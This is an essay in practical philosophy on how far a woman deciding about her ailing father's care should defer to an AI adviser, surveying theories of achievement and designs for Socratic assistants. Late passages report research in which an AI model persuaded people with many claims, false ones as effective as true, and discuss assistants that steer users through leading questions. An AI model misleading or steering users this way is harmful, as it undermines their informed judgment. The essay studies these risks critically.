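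Weak superiority, the relation that earlier allowed her to trade away one choice but not all of them, can become strong superiority. Suppose each decision adds the same value however many others she has made, and each year of comfort does too. If some number of years could match one decision, fifty times as many could match fifty. So if fifty decisions are better than any amount of comfort, a single decision must be as well, which is strong superiority. Cato (2026) argues in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* that even a weak assumption of this sort is enough. Anyone who wants to keep the moderate view must deny that these goods simply add up, as the earlier example did by capping what comfort could contribute.

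The idea that some goods outrank others is old. Kraut (2024) says it fits comfortably with Plato and Aristotle, who place the experience of being a good human being above an oyster's pleasure in feeding. But ranking a good human life above an oyster's doesn't show that judgment outranks friendship or freedom from pain within a human life.

### The experience machine

All three views assume that judgment has some value apart from its results and how it feels. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gives the best-known argument that anything has such value in *The Experience Machine* (1974). He imagines a machine that stimulates the brain so that a person seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while she is really floating in a tank without knowing it. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. We also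 want to be a certain sort of person and to be in contact with reality.

Many people share his reaction. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* reports a study by Weijers in which 84% of participants were averse to plugging in. Some may have been averse only because they disliked the idea of a tank or were attached to the lives they already had.

Deferring to an adviser is not much like plugging in, though. If the woman moves because the adviser recommends it, she really does live near her father and cook his dinner. Nozick also imagines a "result machine", which produces in the world any result that a person would have produced. This machine is closer to an adviser at the fifth degree of reliance, which arranges her affairs before she has raised the question. Nozick finds all these machines disturbing, chiefly for "their living of our lives for us". In 1989,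 he adds that a person on the experience machine would apparently make no choices, and that we want to actually choose, not just seem to.

These remarks bring him close to the constitutive claim, but he mostly reports a reaction rather than arguing for the claim. His cases also remove acting and deciding together. A nurse who spends the night carrying out a doctor's instructions decides little, yet nobody would say that her night was worth no more than one spent in a tank. So his examples support the value of doing things more clearly than the value of deciding what to do.

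They also don't suggest that choosing outweighs everything else. Nozick says he would give up some happiness for a life that improves over time instead of declining, but might choose differently if the declining life contained vastly more happiness. If he weighed choosing the same way, he would treat it as one good among others, and a good enough adviser could make it worth giving up.

### Chess after computers

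An activity can be worth doing oneself even when a machine would do it better. Chess is an example. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and a program on a phone can now beat anyone, yet people still play and still admire champions. A player who secretly takes moves from a computer will play better chess, but tournament organisers will disqualify him if they catch him.

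In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas offer rival explanations of what makes games worth playing. Hurka begins with Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer trying to get a ball into a hole accepts rules against carrying it there by hand, because she wants to play golf. A farmer who harvests by hand isn't playing a game if he would use a machine but can't afford one.

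According to Hurka, good games are valuable partly because they are difficult, and difficult activities are good in themselves. Someone who plays because she loves the difficulty adds a further good, because she loves something good for the feature that makes it good. Suits thought people would still choose difficult activities for their own sake in a utopia that met all their needs. One of his characters could order a house by telepathy but builds it by carpentry because that takes more skill.

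Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, applies a similar idea well beyond games. She defines an achievement as a difficult process, competently carried out, that ends in some product. Climbing Everest is an achievement, but taking a helicopter to the top is not. Difficult activities exercise the will, which Bradford counts among the characteristic human capacities whose exercise makes a life go well. She notes that people bake their own bread even when better bread is easy to get. On her account, the woman would achieve something by competently working through a hard decision, even though the adviser could have done better.

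Bradford's emphasis on effort does not quite fit practical judgment. It suggests that the woman gets more from a decision if she has to struggle with it, but someone who sees at once what her father needs may well be the better judge. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) objects that Bradford's theory focuses too narrowly on the will. It defines an achievement as any activity that fully exercises one or more of a range of human capacities, so a wise decision could qualify even if it came easily.

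Hurka's own way of measuring achievement may even favour the adviser. He gives each achieved goal one point, plus another for every goal achieved as a means to it. Suppose the woman wants her father to live safely at home. For that he needs a suitable house and reliable care, and each of these depends on two smaller tasks. Achieving all seven goals scores 17 points, and failing only at the main one scores 10. She can carry out the same seven steps using the adviser's plan, and if it works 80% of the time while her own would work 60% of the time, her average score rises from 14.2 to 15.6. Hurka also values the skill of keeping track of a complicated plan, but she would still need much of that skill to follow the adviser's. He gives points for carrying out complex projects successfully, with no separate credit for having thought of the plan.

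Tasioulas thinks that the main good in games is play, not achievement. According to *Games and the Good Life*, he holds that any value in achieving something in a game has to come from something good about playing it. That would make games a poor guide to the woman's decision, because she isn't playing.

The comparison with chess fails most obviously because the consequences differ. A lost game harms nobody, but if the woman chooses badly, her father may spend his last winter alone. Hurka says that the goal of a game is trivial in itself, so the activity has to get its value from the process, but the goal of looking after a parent is not trivial. The carpenter in Suits's utopia can enjoy building his own house, but if he insists on building his father's, his father may end up with a leaking roof.

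Hurka also thinks games are a lesser good than equally difficult work that achieves something valuable, which is why we should admire Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela. Part of the extra value of such work comes from producing a good that would not otherwise exist. Hurka observes that in a utopia where people could cure diseases by pushing a button, someone could go through all the procedures of medicine as a game but would miss the value of actually curing anyone. So although the woman's decision may seem more worth keeping than any game, it loses some of the value it would have had in a world without advisers if the adviser would have secured good care for her father anyway.

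### Whether judging badly has any value

Aristotle says that flourishing consists in using reason *well*, so a person who knows that she judges badly may not get the good of exercising her own judgment at all. Similarly, Bradford thinks that even an extremely hard effort is not an achievement if the person is hopelessly confused about what she is doing.

How much a mistake matters depends on whether the value lies in the attempt or in the success. Bradford, in *Failure*, distinguishes exercising practical reason from fulfilling it, which a person does when she attains her end. She adds that getting what one was trying to avoid is bad in itself. The woman is trying to do right by her father and not let him down, so if she chooses wrongly and does let him down, she has failed in this sense.

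Bradford describes several ways of weighing these elements, which lead to different advice. Suppose that exercising judgment about the move is worth up to 6 points, that the woman would get none of these points by deferring, and that she would still lose 4 points by deciding for herself.

- If the attempt counts most, with success adding one point and failure subtracting one, deciding for herself is worth 6.2 points on average, so she should decide.
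- If the attempt counts only when it succeeds, it is worth 6 points 60% of the time, or 3.6 on average, so she should defer.
- If failure turns the value of the attempt into an equal harm, the average falls to 1.2, and she should certainly defer.

Bradford leans towards giving the most weight to the attempt, though she says none of her considerations is decisive. Someone who agrees with her can value the woman's own judgment despite its mistakes, which is harder for an Aristotelian who insists on success.

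The usual reply is that judging well means making good use of the evidence one has. A doctor who prescribes the best treatment for a patient's symptoms has judged well even if the patient turns out to have a rare allergy. By that standard, the woman might judge excellently and still be wrong 40 times in a hundred, because the decisions are hard. Chess partly supports this reply, since a grandmaster who loses to a chess program on a phone hasn't necessarily played badly, and we don't usually measure human excellence against the best machine available.

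But the woman is free to consult her adviser, unlike the grandmaster, who would break the rules by consulting the phone. If she knows the adviser's record, its recommendation is part of her evidence. A doctor who refused to look at a scan because he wanted to make the diagnosis himself would not be judging well on his evidence. So the reply holds in her case if she has no access to the adviser, or if she has good reason to think that it has missed something. If she simply prefers her own view, judging well seems to require her to defer to the adviser.

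### Self-indulgence and the father's share of the cost

If the woman told her father that her plan for him was probably worse than the adviser's, but that she needed to work it out for herself, he could fairly reply that she shouldn't use his old age to practise her judgment.

If she were the only person affected, the complaint would be much weaker. Few of us think that people who spend years learning to play the violin badly should listen to recordings instead. But there is something wrong with making a decision about another person mainly for the sake of making it oneself. In Suits's terms, she would be treating her father's care as a game, refusing the most efficient means so that the activity remained possible.

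A defender of the constitutive claim can answer that someone exercising her judgment need not be thinking about her own flourishing. A woman who visits a friend only because friendship is part of a good life is a poor friend, even though friendship is part of a good life. Similarly, someone who judges well about her father thinks about him, and her flourishing consists partly in doing so. This is a good answer to the charge of vanity. But if she is thinking only about him, and knows that the adviser's judgment would be better for him, it is hard to see why she wouldn't follow it.

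The comparison also changes if he stands to lose as much as she does from a wrong choice. If she decides for herself, they each lose 4 points on average, or 8 in total, while exercising her judgment is still worth only 6. She should defer unless her own good matters more than his. Bradford similarly says that obligations to others often give us stronger reasons than the value of achievement does.

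Even if no gain to the woman could make up for the loss of her own judgment, that would only be a fact about what is good for her. It wouldn't entitle her to make somebody else bear the worse results.

Her father hasn't asked her to come, and if she wrongly stays where she is, he misses a benefit that he may have had no right to demand. But if she overrules good advice about his medicines and makes him ill, she has injured him. She therefore has a much stronger duty to defer about the medicines than about the move. Her father can also say what he prefers, as long as he can understand the question. He might prefer a daughter who makes up her own mind, even at some risk to himself, but he has to accept that risk himself, which a small child or a man with advanced dementia could not do.

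### Which decisions to keep

The woman can't reasonably make every decision herself, so she needs some way to choose which ones to keep. Raz's independence condition allows for cases where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly, but it gives no test for identifying them.

*Autonomy by design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) distinguishes the skill to make informed judgments in some area from the capacity to form values and preferences that are genuinely one's own. AI decision support can affect both. The distinction suggests dividing her decisions into technical ones, where she mainly needs skill, and ones that help settle who she is. Mill's remark about a person's "own mode" of living is much more plausible when she is deciding whether to become her father's carer than when she is choosing a home-care agency.

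A decision's importance is a poor guide to this division. Choosing between two operations may be a matter of life and death and still be a technical question, if the patient only wants to live. Choosing a child's name will probably make little difference to how happy anyone is, but most parents would be appalled at the idea of leaving it to software.

The adviser may also have less of an advantage in the decisions that settle who she is. Villiger discusses choices between options that are "on a par", a relation proposed by the philosopher Ruth Chang. Such options are incommensurable in the sense described earlier, though Chang thinks they can still be compared. Villiger's example is the choice between becoming a physician and a philosopher. Chang thinks a person can *commit* to one option by taking up some feature of it as her own reason, or *drift* into one without doing so. Villiger argues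 that an AI system can help her commit, for instance by mentioning a reason that she recognises and adopts. If she merely accepts its verdict, her commitment does not rest on her own reasons.

If going and staying are on a par, the figures of 60 and 80 don't apply, because there is no right option for the adviser to find. Deciding for herself then doesn't make her results worse. But an adviser may not recognise such cases. Villiger points out that someone who commits to tennis over football behaves just like someone who preferred tennis all along, so a system that learns from behaviour can easily mistake a commitment for a preference. It may then confidently recommend an option when the question is what she will commit herself to.

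*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a related danger, using terms from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person "opts" when she faces a transformative and often irreversible choice as her own, aware of the life she is giving up. She "drifts" when inertia or circumstance carries her into it. Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. If the woman's adviser ranks three plans and she accepts the top one, she seems to have made a large decision, but she may never have asked whether she wanted any of the three lives. Ji acknowledges that people sometimes drift into lives that satisfy them and opt for lives that turn out to be painful. So this argument for facing such choices oneself does not depend on their turning out well.

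Deciding which questions are hers to decide also takes judgment, and the adviser might be better at that too. She can let it help with the sorting without giving up much. If it classifies the choice of an agency as a technical matter, she can check whether she has any view about agencies that she wants to act on. But if she also lets it settle which questions are about who she is, it could leave her with only the unimportant ones.

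Even with this division, she should still take advice on some personal decisions. Suppose a friend of hers has left two violent husbands and wants to marry a man who frightens everyone who knows her. The decision will shape who the friend becomes as much as almost any other, and she has strong reason to distrust her own judgment. Whether the man is dangerous is a question of fact, and she should trust her friends or a good adviser on it over her own impression. She still has to work out for herself what she wants from a marriage, but if they are right about him, she should not marry him in the meantime.

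## Assistants designed to keep the user deliberating

People who want to make certain decisions themselves may still want help with them. If the woman asks a friend whether to move, the friend leaves her more to work out herself by asking what she is afraid of than by saying "Go". Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed AI assistants that intentionally leave part of the deliberation to the user, and the five designs below divide the work differently.

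| Design | What the user brings | What the assistant returns | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser that applies her values | Her values, or answers from which it can infer them | The option that fits them best, or a ranked list | Settles the values and accepts or rejects the advice |
| Socratic assistant | A problem and her first answer to it | Questions and objections that test the answer | Revises the answer and decides |
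| Truth-seeking agent | A question or an opinion | The further questions on which it depends | Answers them and sees whether her opinion survives |
| Explanation framed as a question | A claim she is considering | A question that points towards a possible flaw | Works out whether the flaw is there |
| Answer-first interface | Her own answer | A recommendation, once she has given hers | Compares the two and chooses |

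### Applying the user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, note that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who cares about the environment may drop a cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of. The AI adviser they propose would take her values, gather the facts and tell her which bin to use. If she couldn't state her values, it would ask what she thought appropriate in various situations and infer rules from her answers. She could also pick a ready-made version, such as one that Catholic experts programmed. Whatever her values, built-in limits would stop it from recommending theft or killing.

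This is a good way to deal with the cup. It helps the woman less, whose hardest question is which of her values should come first.

Giubilini and Savulescu expect the advice itself to make people reconsider. Suppose a user wants to do as much good as possible, and the adviser tells her to give away half her income. She may decide that a third is enough, or conclude that she doesn't believe in maximising the good after all. She is trying to reach what philosophers call "reflective equilibrium", a state in which her principles and her judgments about cases fit together. Adjusting them to each other is real deliberation, but she has a reason to begin only if the advice surprises her.

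Lara and Deckers, who proposed the Socratic assistant in 2020, objected that such an adviser leaves its user too passive. She need not understand how the advice follows from her values, so if the machine stopped working she might decide no better than before. They also thought that people, who are often reluctant to change their values, would become more reluctant once a reliable machine had advised them based on those values. Lang's Anchoring Problem also arises from taking the user's existing values as a fixed starting point.

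### Questioning the user's answer

In Lara and Deckers's design, the user proposes an answer first and makes the final decision. The assistant checks her answer against the evidence, asks what she means by any unclear terms, and looks for gaps in her argument. In *AI Moral Enhancement*, the assistant also makes her aware of her own limitations and advises her on carrying out her decision.

Lara and Deckers were partly inspired by older teaching software. One program concerned Dax Cowart, who suffered severe burns in an accident and wanted his doctors to stop treating him. Students watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. The program periodically asked them to decide whether the doctors should let him die, then showed them material that might change their minds. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara later expanded the proposal into "SocrAI",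 a conversational program that would continually question people to develop their ability to evaluate their moral beliefs. Such a program was speculative then, but current language models can hold this kind of conversation.

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, explain why questions might be better for the user than verdicts. In one example, Sonja and Rahij are deciding whether to go for a walk. Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, in which case her knowledge depends on his reliability, or he can point at the window and let her see for herself. They call this second kind of learning "inspiration", and it can work even when the source knows nothing. In another example, Rahij jokes that Sonja has botched the statistics in her new paper, which he hasn't read. She thinks back over the draft and finds a real mistake.

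Landes and colleagues conclude that moral advisers should inspire people instead of acting as authorities, and that Socratic designs are the most promising. But they also point out that inspiration can teach people only what they have the patience and ability to work out. Nobody can work out by reflection who the last Byzantine emperor was. The woman can't work out how fast her father's illness will progress either, and an assistant that answered this question with another question would annoy her.

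### The philosophy tutor

Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, takes a good philosophy tutor as his model. A tutor's opinions influence which questions she raises, but a new student often can't tell what those opinions are. Her job is to make sure the student has faced the main questions about a subject and can still hold his view afterwards. The tutorial can succeed even if they end up disagreeing.

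Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, calls the goal "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for a question. A person's judgment is in equilibrium if, by her own standards, she would keep it whichever questions she considered from an appropriate range. She doesn't have to consider them all, which would take forever, but she has to respond to the ones that come up. The range is also limited, so someone enjoying dinner with friends need not ask whether there are even lovelier friends at another table.

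His assistant would draw on "inquiry complexes", his term for structured sets of questions that a truth-seeking community has come to regard as important. For the woman, one set might come from people who have cared for a dying parent. They would know to ask who will look after *her*, and what she'll do on the day her father refuses to let her in. She could choose which communities' questions to use. Koralus also wants users to own and control these assistants, with strict privacy, because people who suspect someone is listening may censor their own thinking.

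This design could improve the user's deliberation a good deal, but it doesn't leave all of it to her, since the assistant supplies many of the questions.

### Experiments with questions and delays

Two experiments from the early 2020s support parts of these designs. In 2023, Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether arguments about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some people got no help, some got an explanation from an AI system that was always right, and some got the same kind of information phrased as a question. Those who got questions were best at spotting the flawed arguments, even though those who got explanations could have done well simply by believing them.

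In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues gave 199 people a task about the nutritional content of meals, with recommendations from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. They tested three interfaces meant to slow people down. One asked for the person's own answer before showing the recommendation, another made people wait for it, and the third showed it only on request. People using these designs were less likely to follow the system when it was wrong than people who were shown the recommendation and an explanation right away. The designs helped most among people who enjoy thinking hard.

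Both tasks had right answers, and neither experiment followed people long enough to show whether they learned to judge better alone. In Bastani's trial, students who had practised with the tutor did no better alone than those who had practised without AI.

Anthropic has questioned people on a much larger scale, using Claude to interview 80,000 of them about their hopes and fears for AI. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, discussed the interviews in a conversation with McCord that the Cosmos Institute published in 2026. McCord asked him whether Claude makes people better at thinking when they are not using it. Clark thought that having to put their hopes and fears into words must have had some effect on the people interviewed, but said that Anthropic had not measured this effect.

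Clark also gave an example from his own life of answering first. He wrote at length about his difficult relationship with his father, then showed the writing to Claude and asked what to do. Claude told him to go and see his father. Clark thinks he can judge such advice only to the extent that he has already thought about the problem elsewhere. He worries about people who have no diary or other place to form an opinion, because they discover who they are only by talking to the AI.

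### Two conversations about moving

The woman might tell a Socratic assistant that she ought to move because her father needs her. The assistant asks what he needs that only she could give him. She replies that carers could cook and drive, but nobody else would sit with him in the evenings. The assistant asks whether he has said he would like that. He hasn't, and she realises that she has avoided asking because he might say no. The assistant asks whether she would still want to go if he said no, and she is surprised to find that she would. By the end of the conversation she has not decided whether to move, but she is going to ring him, and she knows that she wants to go partly for her own sake.

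She starts by asking a reason-giving assistant what she should do. It recommends moving and gives three reasons: people with her father's illness usually can't live alone after about two years, her employer has taken back staff who left to care for relatives, and she has often said she regrets seeing so little of him. It adds that the strongest reason against going is that she would lose her friends. She points out that her employer is about to close her department, so the second reason is now very weak. The assistant withdraws it and suggests she ask for six months' leave before the closure.

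Socratic questions could not have drawn the two-year forecast out of her, because she didn't know it. The reason-giving assistant did not discover that she was afraid to ask her father what he wanted. She would do better with an assistant that told her the forecast and asked her about the evenings.

### Questions that lead

An assistant can strongly influence someone's decision without recommending anything. Suppose it had asked the woman how she would feel if her father died alone, whether her job would still matter to her in ten years, and who visits him at Christmas. All three are fair questions, but together they would persuade most daughters to leave. If it had asked instead what she had sacrificed to get where she is, she might well have stayed.

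Koralus accepts that phrasing something as a question does not make it harmless. He describes a man in a hurry who would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. The delivery service asks whether he has seen what's most popular today, and for fear of missing out he orders something he wouldn't have chosen on reflection. In the University of Oxford's January 2026 *Vice-Chancellor’s Colloquium on AI Keynote Lecture*, Koralus said that no fixed sequence of questions distinguishes a philosopher from a sophist. They differ in their aim, because a philosopher is trying to find the truth together with the other person. He therefore thinks that an assistant may have to be a truth-seeker with a good deal of autonomy to protect the user's autonomy.

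This gives designers a goal, but it doesn't help the woman much, because she can see the assistant's questions but not the aim behind them. She also can't rely on the assistant to be neutral. Lara and Deckers wanted theirs to have no bias towards any ethical theory, but also to evaluate whether the user's judgment was ethically plausible. *AI Moral Enhancement* observes that this evaluation already brings in some moral content.

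Outsiders could test for steering better than she can. They could have many users bring the assistant the same problem, half of them inclined to go and half to stay, and see what each user favored by the end. If nearly all favored going, the assistant's questions would deserve a close look, but the result wouldn't prove manipulation, because a fair question can also move most people the same way. Koralus gives the example of someone who reads the correct time from a watch that, unknown to her, has stopped. When asked whether she knows what time it is, most people say no, and many then give up the view that knowledge is justified true belief. Koralus argues that they still own the new view because they reached it by their own lights.

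### Friction and company policy

People tend to dislike being made to think. In Buçinca's experiment, participants gave the lowest ratings to the interfaces that most reduced their reliance on wrong recommendations. A company whose assistant asks users many questions may lose customers to a competitor whose assistant just gives answers.

Koralus replies that a good assistant would keep the burden small. A person who has stocked her fridge with care can eat whatever she finds there and still be happy with the choice on reflection. An assistant could similarly arrange most of her affairs so that the easy choice was one she would stand by, and ask her questions only about the rest. That seems right, and it fits the idea that she should keep only certain decisions for herself. Koralus also hopes that assistants will compete in an open market. But he lists ease of use among the things they would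 compete on, and an assistant that just gives answers is the easiest to use.

Companies have mostly added features that make users do more of the thinking in settings where users have already agreed to work, such as education. In 2025, Anthropic released a learning mode for universities, OpenAI released a study mode for ChatGPT, and Google released a "Guided Learning" mode for Gemini. All three use questions and hints to take students through problems. Students can turn off ChatGPT's study mode at any time, and they are most likely to want to when a problem gets hard.

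The companies' general policies are less demanding. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her skills needs a different kind of help. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to help users make their own best decisions and not to pursue an agenda of their own.

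These are sensible policies, but under both Anthropic's test and Dworkin's account of autonomy, Claude has no reason to hold back if the woman endorses leaving the large questions to it. Someone who accepts the constitutive claim would have to persuade her to ask for a different kind of assistant.

Clark went a little further, suggesting to McCord that AI companies may need to ask users whether they have had enough, as Nintendo and Netflix do. An assistant could notice that someone had talked to it many times about a relationship, and encourage her to speak to the people in it. But he called the question of where to draw that line "deeply frightening", because it depends on how far to put people's welfare above their right to run their own lives.

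### Withholding an answer

Suppose it's midnight and the woman is tired of questions. She asks the assistant what it thinks she should do. It could give her an excellent answer, but it asks what she thinks instead. She is 41 and hasn't asked to be taught. Sunstein's phrase "choice-requiring paternalism" seems to describe this well.

The objection is strongest when the question has a factual answer. If she asks whether two of her father's medicines are safe together, an assistant that invites her to reflect puts him in danger in order to educate her. The objection is weaker when she asks how much her career should count, since the assistant may have no single right answer to give.

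Her consent makes a large difference. *Positive Alignment* contrasts "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. The assistant is doing what the woman wanted if she asked it last month not to give her verdicts about her family, but not if the company decided that questions would be good for her. The constitutive claim may give her a reason to choose a Socratic assistant, but it doesn't give the company a right to choose one for her. Mill likewise thought that nobody may force a person to develop her character.

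Consent given last month doesn't quite settle what to do at midnight, though, because her earlier and present wishes now conflict. A short delay seems a fair compromise. The assistant could ask her to write two sentences about which way she is leaning and then tell her what it thinks. This answer-first design is the least paternalistic of those that make the user do some work, because she still gets the assistant's answer. A tutor may reasonably keep her opinion to herself but shouldn't deny having one, and the assistant should likewise admit that it has a view if it does.

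### Reasons from a better persuader

If the adviser gives its reasons, the woman can weigh them, which is supposed to keep her at the third degree of reliance. But the adviser may be much better at arguing than she is at evaluating arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports four experiments relevant to this worry. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which they were talking to.

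The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a conversation about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved people another 4.6 points. When 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI, they still lost. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

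The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims correlated closely with how much they persuaded people. This agrees with earlier research, summarised in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which found that the amount of factual content mattered more than tailoring the message to the individual.

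Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people felt they had learned as much from them. This is a concern in a way that being moved by 37 good reasons would not be. The proportion of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). They were apparently taking a lot on trust while feeling well informed. A woman who received reasons at that rate might believe she had weighed the recommendation when she had mostly agreed with it.

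These experiments differ from her case in important ways. The researchers had told the AI to persuade, and an honest adviser would have other instructions. People may also know less about British policy than about their own fathers, and the AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among those who already knew more about the issue. The effect also faded. By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But even an effect that lasted only a fortnight would give the woman time to resign and give up her flat.

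Not all of this would trouble Giubilini and Savulescu. They hoped their adviser would perhaps even be a "persuader", helping people towards better moral views. If the adviser is right, its persuasiveness will improve her results. But it doesn't show that the judgment was hers, since the same skill could probably have moved her towards staying.

Koralus can reply that his tutor isn't trying to convince anyone. That matters, but replacing facts with questions may not be enough to prevent persuasion. In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, but the persuaders were still using these methods to persuade, and an AI might be better at it.

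The experiment with the restricted AI suggests a more practical safeguard: giving fewer reasons, more slowly. The woman could check three reasons in an evening, but not 37. The adviser still wouldn't be neutral, since the restricted AI moved people about as far as the coached debaters did. She would also have to take some facts on trust, however slowly they came, and depend on the company to make sure they were true. She could ask for the best case for staying, at the same length, and wait a week before giving notice. If she could then tell her father why she was coming and answer his objections without going back to the adviser, the reasons would be her own in a way they weren't when she first read them.
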